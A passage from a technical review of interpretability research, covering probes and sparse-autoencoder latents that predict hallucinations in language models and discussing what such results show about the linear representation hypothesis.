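Here m₁ is the latent's mean value before correct answers, s₁ is its standard deviation and n₁ is the number of correct answers. The same symbols with a 2 refer to wrong answers. As before, they ranked each latent by its worst score across the types of name. (With this sign, a latent that is stronger before errors gets a negative score, so a search for uncertainty has to reverse it.)

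The value of t grows with the number of answers, so a latent can have a large t without being a good detector. Suppose the values in each group follow a bell curve and the two means are half a standard deviation apart. With 1,000 answers in each group, t is about 11, but the AUROC is only 0.64.

The best latent reached an AUROC of 73.2 out of 100 on the test questions. Given one question that Gemma 2B answers correctly and one that it gets wrong, the latent ranks them in the right order about 73% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines the share of wrong answers it flags with the share of its flags that are correct, was 72. That score means little without the share of wrong answers in the test, because flagging every answer would also give 72 if 56% of them were wrong. The test left out basketball players because the model refused almost all of those questions. The chat version of Gemma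 2 9B showed a similar separation.

The latent's behaviour on ordinary web text supports calling it an uncertainty latent. It activates on passages about a fire whose cause is still under investigation, a patient whose condition police did not disclose and a game whose platforms are listed as "TBA". It also raises the logits of words related to the unknown.

It is less clear what the latent detects before a wrong answer. The questions cover both familiar and unfamiliar names, so a latent that only registered unfamiliar names would predict many errors. Some facts are also harder than others, whatever the name. A model is more likely to know a city's country than its elevation, so a latent that responded to questions about elevation would also predict errors. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same type of question, about equally familiar names, would control for both.

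### Familiar names and wrong answers in Bielik

In July 2026, Brzezinka's *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* measured familiarity and accuracy on the same names. Four Bielik models were each given 504 prompts, one per name, with 42 well-known, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each of four categories (athletes, cities, writers and musicians). Brzezinka read the activations at the last token of the question, before the model began its answer.

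His measures of familiarity need no training. If aᵢ is the activation of unit i in an MLP layer, then

pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σⱼ aⱼ²

is that unit's share of the layer's activity. The first measure is Σ pᵢ², which is 1 if a single unit has all the activity and 1/n if n units share it equally. The second is the entropy −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which rises as the activity spreads out. The better of the two separated well-known from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in every model and category. A linear probe reached 0.99 to 1.00.

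For the athletes, he also sampled five answers per name and had Claude Opus 4.8 check them. An answer passed the strict check if it was factually correct. The lenient check allowed omissions but not a wrong sport or a major invented achievement. A name passed only if all five answers did. The last column shows how well a linear probe separated the well-known athletes who passed the lenient check from those who failed it.

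| Bielik model | Well-known or invented (AUROC, no training) | Correct, strict | Correct, lenient | Right or wrong among well-known (AUROC, probe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.946 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 | 0.681 |
| 4.5B | 0.984 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 | 0.762 |
| 7B | 0.957 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 | 0.706 |
| 11B | 0.972 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 | 0.929 |

The smallest model separates famous from invented athletes almost as well as the largest, yet it rarely describes a famous one without error. The strict counts overstate its errors somewhat, because answers stopped after 64 tokens and an unreadable verdict from the judge counted as wrong, but the lenient counts show the same pattern. Separating famous from invented names is an easy test, though, so the high scores don't show that small models recognise as many names as large ones.

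The values in the last column are weaker evidence than they look, because each comes from the best layer, and picking the best of dozens of layers gives a good score even when there is nothing to find. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels of 84 names and repeated the selection, the top 5% of scores started at 0.70 to 0.74. With only 42 names, chance scores should be even higher. He also varied how many of the five answers had to be correct. In the eight combinations with at least eight names in each group, the probe scored from 0.58 to 0.93 and the better of the two untrained measures from 0.68 to 0.78. The 0.929 for the largest model may be real, but it depends on nine athletes that the model got wrong. The activations may still contain information about accuracy, but nobody could read it reliably from so few names.

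Brzezinka compared his measures with semantic entropy, which takes several answers to the same question, groups them by meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups. A model that names a different sport each time gets a high score. In the 11B model, semantic entropy predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.872 across all 126 athletes, including the obscure and invented ones, while the activation measures were tested on the 42 famous ones. The study concludes that semantic entropy succeeds where the activation measures fail, but the comparison favours semantic entropy because unfamiliar names make errors easier to predict.

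### Before and after the answer

In his second study, Brzezinka tested both kinds of detector on the same names, using 240 real names and 80 invented ones for the largest model in each of four families. He trained the familiarity probe on other names, and only to tell real names from invented ones. He again calculated semantic entropy from five finished answers. The table gives AUROCs for telling real names from invented ones, and for telling real names that the model mostly gets wrong from those it mostly gets right.

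| Model | Real or invented: probe | Real or invented: semantic entropy | Wrong or right: probe | Wrong or right: semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 0.934 | 0.750 | 0.764 | 0.805 |
| PLLuM-12B | 0.903 | 0.585 | 0.722 | 0.782 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.859 | 0.480 | 0.914 | 0.806 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.871 | 0.477 | 0.409 | 0.761 |

The probe is much better at detecting invented names. Semantic entropy is more consistent at detecting wrong answers, but the differences between the best detectors are too small to be reliable. Qwen3-14B mostly got the answer right for only 7 of the 240 real names, so its score of 0.914 depends on very few cases.

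The scoring explains Gemma-4's 0.409, which would otherwise mean that familiar names lead to more errors. Gemma-4 often refuses questions about unfamiliar people, and the judge marked about 88% of explicit refusals as correct. When the model did answer, it was mostly right for only 13 of 149 names, too few to test either detector.

The same problem affects Brzezinka's comparison of the detectors as filters. A filter ranks questions by risk and lets the model answer only the safest ones. Its score is the average error rate over all possible cut-offs, so lower is better. Averaged over the four models, the probe scores 0.797 and semantic entropy 0.708. Three other detectors, which read the activations of a finished answer, score between 0.737 and 0.773. Without Gemma-4, the averages are 0.825 for the probe, 0.817 for semantic entropy and 0.862 to 0.895 for the other three. The advantage of waiting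 for the answer therefore mostly disappears in the models that never refuse. The probe also needs only one pass over the question, so it can send a risky question to a search tool before the model writes anything.

Familiarity helps to predict errors in this test. In Bielik-11B and Qwen3-14B, it improved predictions even after Brzezinka accounted for page views and the type of name (p = 0.013 and p < 0.001). This fits the first study, because most of these names are obscure. Models make more mistakes about obscure names, and familiarity can be used to distinguish those from famous names, but it is less useful for finding mistakes in answers about famous names.

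A finished answer can also contain clues to its correctness that the question doesn't. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, trained probes to detect wrong answers in 12 models and then blocked attention from the key words of the question. This changed the probe's prediction for some answers but hardly affected it for others, even when the model processed the answer with no question at all. The answers whose predictions changed tended to involve more popular names and were more often correct. Luo and colleagues conclude that models use one signal of truthfulness for facts they have learned and another for facts they haven't.

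The method may have produced some of that pattern. If blocking the question makes the probe classify most answers as wrong, the classifications that change will mostly be those of answers it had classified as correct. The first group would then be more accurate, and its names more popular, whatever signals the model used. The test without the question still shows that a probe can classify an answer using the answer alone, which a probe applied only to the question can't do.

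### Probes for longer answers

A long answer can mix true and invented details, so a single score for the question is of limited use. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025, revised February 2026), Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained probes that score every token as the model writes. Obeso and Ferrando did this work at MATS, again with Nanda, as a follow-up to the entity study.

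The researchers asked models for detailed answers about science, famous people, publications and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out names, dates and citations, searched the web for each one, and labelled it as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted the last two labels as hallucinations. A person who checked 50 items agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of them. In a second check, the researchers planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, and the labelling caught 80.6% of them but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items.

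At those error rates, if one item in five were really false, about 44% of the "hallucinated" labels would be wrong. Some of these mistakes are probably systematic, because obscure real people are harder to confirm on the web than famous ones, and unconfirmed items are labelled as hallucinations. A probe that detected only obscurity would match some of these wrong labels, and those matches would be scored as correct.

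The linear probe is a logistic regression on each token's activation at a layer about 95% of the way through the model. It estimates the probability that the token belongs to a hallucinated item. An item's score is the highest probability among its tokens. Training starts by penalising mistakes on every token and gradually shifts to the highest-scoring token in each item, because in an item such as "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong.

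A second version adds LoRA adapters, small trainable matrices in every layer before the probe. Training adjusts the adapters and the probe together, so it also changes the activations the probe reads. The table gives AUROCs for two Llama models. The baseline column shows the best of three measures of uncertainty: how improbable the chosen tokens were, how spread out the predictions were, and semantic entropy.

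| Test | Model | Best baseline | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 8B | 0.760 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| LongFact (long answers) | 70B | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench (medical, not in training) | 8B | 0.665 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| HealthBench (medical, not in training) | 70B | 0.647 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 8B | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
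| TriviaQA (short answers) | 70B | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH (not in training) | 8B | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
| MATH (not in training) | 70B | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

On long answers, both probes perform far better than the uncertainty measures. In the 8B model, however, the best baseline beats the linear probe on trivia and slightly on mathematics. Probes trained only on long answers score within 0.05 of those trained on short answers when tested on trivia, but probes trained only on short answers score about 0.10 lower than those trained on long answers when tested on long ones. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) independently found that simple probes work on long answers from models with up to 405 billion parameters. These probes performed about as well as methods that sample many answers, with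 up to 100 times less computation.

The mathematics result is surprising because the training labels covered names, dates and citations. Obeso and colleagues suggest that the probes detect a more general sign of correctness. Solution length may be part of the explanation. They score a whole solution by its highest-scoring token, and a long solution has more chances to contain a high score. Hard problems tend to need longer solutions and produce more mistakes, so it would be useful to compare the probes with a predictor that uses only length.

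Most of what the adapter version detects can also be read along a single direction in the ordinary model. The linear probe, which leaves the model unchanged, achieves 90% to 97% of the adapter version's margin over chance across the eight rows.

The remaining gap doesn't show that the original model stores the rest of the information in a nonlinear form, because the adapters may bring in information from earlier layers or compute something the original model never did. They also have many more parameters to fit. On mathematics in the 70B model, they raise the AUROC by only 0.011, and at a false-alarm rate of 10% they catch fewer errors than the linear probe (65% against 69%), so some of their advantage may be specific to the kind of text used to train them.

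The adapters don't have to change the model's writing much. When training strongly penalised changes to the 8B model's predictions, the AUROC on LongFact was still 0.890, and answer quality and exam scores stayed about the same. But the adapters still change the activations, so the result is evidence about what training can add to a model as well as what was already there.

Neither probe tests what causes a hallucination. Obeso and colleagues did not push activations along the probe's direction to see whether the model invents more or fewer names. They did use the probe's scores to stop the 70B model mid-answer and replace the answer with "I don't know", but the scores can flag hallucinations well without detecting their cause. Reducing hallucinations meaningfully this way also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

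Probes trained on one model also detected hallucinations in text from other models, usually with an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on their own model's text. This makes a purely internal cause less likely, because a model reading another model's text has no access to the process that produced it. The probe must be using how the reading model processes the text, such as whether it recognises a name or finds a date plausible. The same signal could account for much of the probe's success on the model's own text.

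### Recall or truth

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that such signals mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, and are weak evidence of whether its answer is true. Their example is Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. They say this association helps a model complete a sentence about where he studied, but can also lead it to give Chicago as his birthplace. In both cases the model recognises the name and draws on what it has learned about him.

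They tested this on 12,293 factual prompts with LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. To sort the wrong answers, they blocked attention to the name and measured how much the predicted next token changed. They called an error associated if this change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. They then trained probes to separate each kind of error from correct answers.

| Detector | Associated, LLaMA | Unassociated, LLaMA | Associated, Mistral | Unassociated, Mistral |
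|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

All four detectors find unassociated errors easily and do much worse on associated ones. Some of this gap follows from the definition, since associated errors are those that depend on the name as strongly as correct answers do. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for their measurements of attention. The large overlap between associated errors and correct answers in the activations at the name and at the last token was less predictable. The probes still beat chance on associated errors, so the activations may hold some information about truth, or the probes may have learned which types of question cause more mistakes.

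Associated errors make up only 16% of LLaMA's mistakes overall, but about three in ten of its mistakes on the most popular names. For those names, 14% of all answers are associated errors and 34% are unassociated errors. A detector that works well on a random list of names could therefore miss many of the mistakes in answers about famous people.

Training a model to refuse has the same problem. After Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It refused only 28% of questions that had led to associated errors, about the same share as the 29.5% it refused of questions it had originally answered correctly. When they trained it on questions that had led to associated errors instead, it still refused only 33% of such questions.

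Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, reaches a more optimistic conclusion, though not in direct reply. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a linear probe on one middle layer scored between 0.904 and 1.000 on four benchmarks, and Aiersilan says the probe reads a truthfulness signal. The two results are compatible if the benchmarks contain few errors like the one about Obama. Methods that compare several sampled answers did not exceed 0.541 in the same tests, although semantic entropy, which is one of these methods, predicts errors fairly well in the studies above. This suggests that the benchmarks measure something other than a model's uncertainty about its own answers, so high scores on them are weak evidence against Cheang and colleagues, who separated errors by how the model produced them.

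The same question applies to the probes for long answers. "Obama was born in Chicago" contains a real person and a real city, and only the relation between them is false. Obeso and colleagues call such errors a core limitation of their method, although their labels sometimes cover whole phrases and so include a few. They don't score these errors separately, so their AUROC of about 0.9 doesn't show how often the probes would catch a false statement about a name the model recognises.

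## What the two studies add to the evidence for linear representation

A probe that flags wrong answers shows that a linear classifier can read something from a model's activations. It doesn't show whether the model uses the same direction, whether one direction is enough, or whether models store most properties this way. The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" covers all of these questions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

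It helps to separate four claims:

1. A linear classifier can read the property from the activations.
2. The model uses that direction when it produces its output.
3. One dimension is enough to hold the property.
4. Models store features in general along directions.

Lee and colleagues say the first claim is about how a representation forms and the second is about its use. They argue that testing either one requires specifying the model, the place in the model, the property and the texts. The choice of property alone can determine the result. In earlier work, a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello stored the board linearly, but as "my stone" and "your stone" rather than black and white. Linear probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99% accuracy, while probes for black against white were right only 62 to 75% of the time, which had looked like evidence of a non-linear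 code.

If the fourth claim covers all features, a single counterexample refutes it, but if it covers only some, nothing can refute it, because any counterexample may be one of the exceptions.

### Reading a concept and changing it

For a model's last layer, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, worked out how the first two claims relate. At that point the model has one vector λ for the text so far and one vector γ for each word it could write next. A word's logit is λ · γ(word), so for two candidate words

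log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)).

If γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and the differences for all similar pairs point in the same direction r, then the log-odds of the feminine word are a positive multiple of λ · r for every pair. This makes r a linear probe for gender that needs no training. It is also less affected by correlations in a dataset than a trained probe. For example, if the French texts in a dataset are mostly about men, a trained probe for gender may partly detect French, while r depends only on the word pairs.

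Changing the concept requires a second direction, s. Adding c times s to λ changes the log-odds in proportion to c(s · r), so s · r must be positive. To keep the choice between English and French unchanged, s must also be perpendicular to q, the direction that reads the language. If r = (1, 0) and q = (0.6, 0.8), adding r raises the gender reading by 1 but also raises the language reading by 0.6. Adding s = (0.8, −0.6) raises the gender reading by 0.8 and leaves the language reading unchanged. In this example, the steering direction s is 37 degrees away from the reading direction r.

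Park and colleagues close this gap by measuring angles differently. Training constrains only the products λ · γ. One could stretch all the γ vectors and apply the opposite change to λ without altering a single prediction, so the ordinary angle between two directions has no special status. They choose a measure, the causal inner product, that puts concepts at right angles if they can vary independently. Under this measure r and s coincide. They estimate it from the covariance of the word vectors,

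⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v,

and assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one such concept tells you nothing about the value of another.

This account suggests that the success of DAS on sentiment doesn't have to come from a dormant pathway. In the last layer, the difference between positive and negative texts corresponds to s, and the gradient of the logit difference corresponds to r. These directions can differ even when the model stores the concept linearly, and DAS gains its lead by compromising between them. A sparse autoencoder doesn't have to compromise, because each latent has encoder weights for reading and a separate decoder direction for writing.

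The account also limits what cosine similarities can show. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. If stretched copies of a space count as the same, the angle between two directions is not fixed, because stretching can change it. Identical directions stay identical under any stretch, so the near-perfect matches between the regression and mean-difference directions are fairly safe. The 73-degree angle between two sentiment directions in StableLM-3B is less informative, because stretching the space could make it much smaller or larger.

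However, these theorems cover only the last layer. The sentiment direction transferred best in the middle layers, and the two entity latents in Gemma 2 2B are in layers 13 and 15 of 26. Lee and colleagues point out that most experiments find the clearest linear structure in middle layers, and that nobody has explained why.

The experimental support for the causal inner product is also disputed. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the right angles Park's group found appear almost everywhere, including where they shouldn't. In a space with thousands of dimensions, even random vectors are nearly at right angles. This weakens the evidence for that geometry, but the algebra connecting reading with steering still holds.

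### The two studies against the four claims

| Claim | Earlier probing | Sentiment | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| A linear classifier can read the property | Well supported for many properties, using labels | Well supported, even without labels | Supported, though fame may explain part of it |
| The model uses the direction | True in some cases and not in others | Supported by swapping natural values | Supported mainly by strong steering |
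| One dimension is enough | Unlikely for part of speech in BERT | Roughly true for good against bad | Doubtful for either latent alone |
| Features in general are linear | Many separate examples | One more example | One more example |

The first claim had plenty of support before 2023, so both studies add most to the claims in the second and third rows. Their results contrast sharply with *Amnesic Probing*, which had to delete 264 directions to remove 12 parts of speech from BERT. Part of the difference comes from the number of classes, since a linear classifier needs at most one direction to separate two classes but up to 11 to separate 12. This doesn't explain the large gap between 11 and 264.

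Some of this gap may come from when each study stopped deleting directions. Elazar and colleagues continued until no new linear probe could beat guessing, while Tigges and colleagues deleted one direction per layer and looked at the model's answers. A model can fail to classify a review even though a new probe could still read some sentiment from its activations. The sentiment result is therefore strong evidence about what the model uses, but weaker evidence that no sentiment remains elsewhere.

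Neither study provides much evidence for the fourth claim. Sentiment was already a promising candidate because Radford and colleagues had found a single unit that tracked it. Ferrando and colleagues picked the best latents out of more than 400,000. We can't learn what share of a model's features are linear from examples chosen because they work, however many we collect.

### One axis or two detectors

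Unlike the sentiment axis, each of the two entity latents is silent below a threshold. With encoder weights w, a constant b and a threshold θ, a latent fires when

x · w + b > θ.

A latent fires by the same rule a linear classifier uses, so the separation scores show how well a flat boundary divides known names from unknown ones. The scores count only whether a latent fires, so they don't show that a higher value means a more familiar name. Swapping sentiment values between reviews is a better test of whether a direction works as a scale, because the size of the value affects the result.

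*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) points out that a flat boundary can also separate classes that lie on curved surfaces. If names were arranged along an arc from obscure to famous, a straight cut through the middle would separate the two ends perfectly, although no single direction would follow the arc. Good detection is therefore evidence for the first claim but little evidence for the third.

Two detectors may still suit names better than one axis. "Good" has a natural opposite, while the alternative to a familiar name could be an unfamiliar name or a word that isn't a name. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the formal account to features without a natural contrast, such as whether a text is about an animal. With two latents, a model can represent a familiar name, an unfamiliar name and an ordinary word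 as three different states. A single axis would have to place ordinary words between familiar and unfamiliar names, where they could be confused with half-familiar names.

Whichever description is better, Che and Li's swaps in Gemma suggest that neither latent holds all the information about recognition that affects refusals.

### Natural values, strong pushes and transfer

Lee and colleagues propose a strict standard for showing that a model uses a representation: changing the representation should change the output as the corresponding change to the input would. Swapping the sentiment of two real reviews fits this standard well, but strongly steering the entity latents does not. When Che and Li swapped the latents' natural values instead, the effects were small.

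In the last layer, the strength of a push would hardly matter, because adding more of s keeps shifting the log-odds at the same rate. Earlier layers are less simple. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) builds on evidence that real activations tend to lie on plateaus, where small changes have little effect on later layers. Between plateaus, the output changes quickly.

Plateaus would complicate both kinds of test. A strong push may carry the activation across several boundaries into a region it never normally reaches. A natural-sized change to one latent may leave the activation on the same plateau, even if the model uses that latent, because other signals can hold it there. The small effects Che and Li measured are therefore good evidence that the latents don't control refusal by themselves, but weaker evidence that the model doesn't use them.

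Each study also showed that its directions transfer. The sentiment direction found with template sentences also worked on real reviews in the same model, so it represents more than the wording of the template. The entity latents transferred from the base model to the chat model, which mainly shows that fine-tuning preserved the directions.

Transfer to new texts is the more relevant kind of transfer for linearity. The entity study also shows some of it, because the latents separated new names and worked across players, films, songs and cities. Its evidence that detection generalises is therefore about as good as the sentiment study's. Its causal evidence generalises less clearly, because the main test used strong steering on questions about the same four types of name.

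### Could the methods have found anything else?

The most serious objection to both studies is that they assumed what they set out to support. It has three premises:

1. DAS searches only for directions and flat subspaces.
2. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations from directions, so every latent has one by construction.
3. Methods like these return directions no matter how the model stores the property.

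It follows that finding a direction can't by itself show that a model stores anything linearly.

The first two premises are true by definition. Ferrando and colleagues cite the linear representation hypothesis as the motivation for sparse autoencoders. The third premise is also true, but the direction that DAS always returns may be useless.

An experiment on small recurrent networks shows this clearly. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained networks to read up to nine random symbols and repeat them. Each network had to hold the whole sequence in one vector before repeating it. They used a variant of DAS to look for a separate linear subspace for each position, and tested these subspaces by swapping symbols between sequences. Geiger, who worked on the sentiment study, also worked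 on this one.

| Size of the vector | Sequences repeated correctly | Linear swap works | Magnitude-based swap works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The two smallest networks do the task well, but the linear search fails completely on them. Searching for pairs of neighbouring symbols didn't help either, though it worked 97% of the time at size 256. The method succeeded on a similarly small control network that received no feedback from its own output, so it isn't simply too weak for small networks.

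The small networks stored the symbols at different magnitudes, much as decimal numbers do with digits. In 37, the tens and units digits share one number line. Changing the 7 to a 4 means subtracting 3, whatever the tens digit is. But you can't use a single cut-off to tell whether the units digit is a 7, because 17, 27 and 37 all end in 7 and have other numbers between them. To read the units, you first have to remove the tens. The researchers call this way of storing symbols an onion representation, because you have to peel off the larger layers to get to the smaller ones.

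In this example, one can replace the symbol at a given position by adding a fixed vector, which is the difference between the two symbols, scaled for that position. This looks just like steering, yet the positions have no linear subspaces of their own. Successful steering therefore doesn't guarantee that a linear probe could read the property. Nor does a successful probe show that the model uses the property.

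In the largest network, the linear swap works every time and the magnitude-based swap works 94% of the time. A successful linear test shows that a linear description fits, but another description may fit almost as well.

### How far the reply reaches

A linear search can fail, so a direction that works well is evidence for linear representation. The best reply to the objection is therefore that the directions transfer to new data, they beat random directions, and removing them leaves little behind.

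Transfer matters most. If a property has only two values, linearity means that the step from one value to the other is about the same in every context. Any two points lie on a straight line, so the average positive review and the average negative review will always define a direction, whether or not it applies in other contexts. The step between "horrible" and "incredible" in a template also changed the verdict on many real reviews, even when the mean difference supplied the direction. The linear hypothesis predicts this transfer, which would have failed if the step had pointed somewhere different in each context.

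Still, the mean difference reversed only 17.4% of those verdicts, and some of the rest may involve steps that vary with context. The result supports a shared step, but it doesn't rule out others.

Random controls show that an arbitrary disturbance of the same kind doesn't have the same effect as the fitted direction. They don't test whether the code is linear, because a random direction is just as linear as the fitted one. To test that, researchers would need to fit a linear code and a non-linear one with similar flexibility and see which transfers better. Csordás's group did this, but neither the sentiment study nor the entity study did.

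Testing what remains after a direction is removed is more informative. At the commas in real reviews, removing the sentiment direction did nearly as much harm as deleting the whole activation, so any non-linear code there could have contributed little. At the emotional words in GPT2-small, something besides the direction also matters. In the entity study, the removal test measured refusals rather than recognition, so we can't tell how much information about the names remained in the model.

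The reply works well for sentiment. For names, it works for detection but only partly for the claim that the model uses these particular latents.

### Why not search for non-linear codes?

If linear methods assume the linearity they are meant to test, the obvious remedy is to allow non-linear ones. Csordás and colleagues note that the theory behind these causal tests permits them. The experimenter can use any reversible function to convert an activation into new coordinates, swap one coordinate, and convert the result back.

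Sutter, Minder and colleagues argued in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that this freedom makes the tests trivial. Suppose the translating function contains a copy of all the model's remaining layers. It can then compute the model's verdict in advance and store it in the first coordinate. Swapping this coordinate between a positive and a negative review reverses the output every time. The experimenter seems to have found the model's representation of sentiment, even though the function computed the verdict itself.

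Hewitt and Liang had used random word tags to show the same problem in flexible probes. A causal test that puts no limit on the function can also have this problem, but with interventions instead of predictions.

This weakens the circularity objection. Restricting the test to linear maps biases the result, but it also makes failure possible, and passing a test is evidence only if the test could have failed. Other restrictions can also be useful. The magnitude-based swap, for example, is non-linear but still quite rigid, because it uses one set of symbol vectors and a simple rule for how the scale changes with position. A non-linear code with few adjustable parts could be compared fairly with a direction if it were tested on data it wasn't fitted to.

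A code can also fall between linear and non-linear. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes storing features linearly from being able to extract them linearly. An activation may be a sum of so many directions that a linear map can't recover each one accurately, while a non-linear method can. The paper proves a gap between linear storage and linear extraction. It also finds that the number of features a model can store may grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even when the features must be both stored and extractable linearly. A shortage of space alone therefore doesn't force a large model to use onion codes.

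### Days of the week in a circle

The clearest challenge to the one-dimensional claim in language models concerns days and months. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) first defines when a two-dimensional feature is just two simpler features side by side. Either of two conditions is enough. The first is that the axes can be rotated so that the two coordinates are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be. The second is that the feature is a mixture, with some points on a lower-dimensional piece and the rest elsewhere, as with a separate detector for each breed of dog. Points spread around a circle fail both conditions, because a point's horizontal position limits its vertical position to two values.

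The researchers used sparse autoencoders to search for such features. They grouped latents with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the shapes these activations formed. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. The three groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 on a combined measure of how hard they are to break down. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B.

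They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with an average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this worked almost as well as swapping the entire activation. This is a strict test because the averaging removes most other information about the day. GPT-2 also has the circles but solved only 8 of the 49 day problems, so a model can have them without being able to calculate with them.

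This refutes the claim that one dimension is always enough, but not the broader idea of linear storage, because each circle lies in a plane that a linear map can extract. Engels and colleagues agree that the circles are linear in that wider sense. They found few other features of this kind that they could interpret, and they don't know whether more exist.

Their definition gives researchers a way to choose between describing sentiment as one axis and describing it as two detectors, a choice Tigges's group regarded as not well defined. In an idealised version of the V shape that Choi and Weber found, positive emotions lie on one straight arm and negative emotions on the other. That is a mixture of two one-dimensional features, so it can be split into a positive detector and a negative one. If real texts often combined both feelings, as "bittersweet" does, the points would fill the space between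 the arms and the split would no longer work.

An autoencoder can represent a circle only by dividing it among many latents with similar directions. The known and unknown latents in the entity study could likewise be pieces of a larger shape. Ferrando and colleagues scored each latent separately, so their search wouldn't have revealed such a shape.

### What models do with the circles

Later researchers agree that the circles exist but question what they mean. Engels's group had found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" shifts it towards Tuesday. This suggested a continuous ring on which positions between two days represent the time of day.

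Gupta and colleagues tested this idea in October 2026, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They found the same shifts, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day along the ring changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size along the direction outside the ring that separates late from early changed it by one to two hours.

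Activations from ordinary text also leave gaps between the days. The researchers took 49,678 web page excerpts, each ending in a day of the week, and made seven versions of each that differed only in the day. The activations for any one day were widely scattered, but subtracting the average of each excerpt's seven versions removed most of the scatter and left seven separate clusters. They conclude that the model has seven distinct states arranged in a circle.

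Two details of this work support the linear hypothesis. The time of day, which had seemed to need a curve, lies mostly along one direction, nearly at right angles to the circle of days. Changing the surrounding text also shifts the representations of all seven days together, so the step from Monday to Tuesday stays about the same across contexts. A sum of separate features would behave like this. However, the days still need two dimensions, and the researchers say the circular arrangement isn't spurious.

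In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out what comes six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February. It could in principle have rotated halfway round the circle of months instead. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from this question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. The same 28 neurons in layer 18 contribute to sums for months, days, hours and plain numbers.

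This is compatible with the earlier interventions. Later layers can use the circle at the word "August" to identify the month, even if the calculation at the end of the prompt uses numbers. But the model represents a sum partly by its position in cycles of 2, 5 and 10, much as the last digit of a number repeats every ten steps. These are circular too, so the calculation isn't one-dimensional even though it doesn't use the twelve-month circle. The researchers had to amplify these cycles tenfold to steer the answers reliably, which suggests that the cycles don't account for the whole calculation.

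A model may also use a linear direction when its representations lie on a curve. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports that the language model Qwen represents numbers on a curve but compares them using linear representations that affect its answer. Similarly, even if representations of emotions form a V, a model that only has to decide between "positive" and "negative" could read a single value from that shape.

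### When the direction turns

A single direction is less adequate if the direction that separates neighbouring values changes along the scale. *The Shape of Beliefs*, which studies how models represent estimates such as the average of a distribution, reports that this can happen. A probe then needs at least two dimensions. A direction fitted to the two ends of the scale would still distinguish high values from low ones, but it could be poor at distinguishing two values near the same end.

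This could easily happen with sentiment. The templates contrast praise with condemnation, so the direction fitted to them runs from one arm of the V to the other, while the difference between mild and strong praise runs along one arm. Tigges's group reduced the treebank's finer labels to "positive" and "negative" before testing, which removed the distinctions that would have revealed such a turn. A direct test would fit one direction to mild and strong praise, another to mild and strong criticism, and compare both with the original direction.

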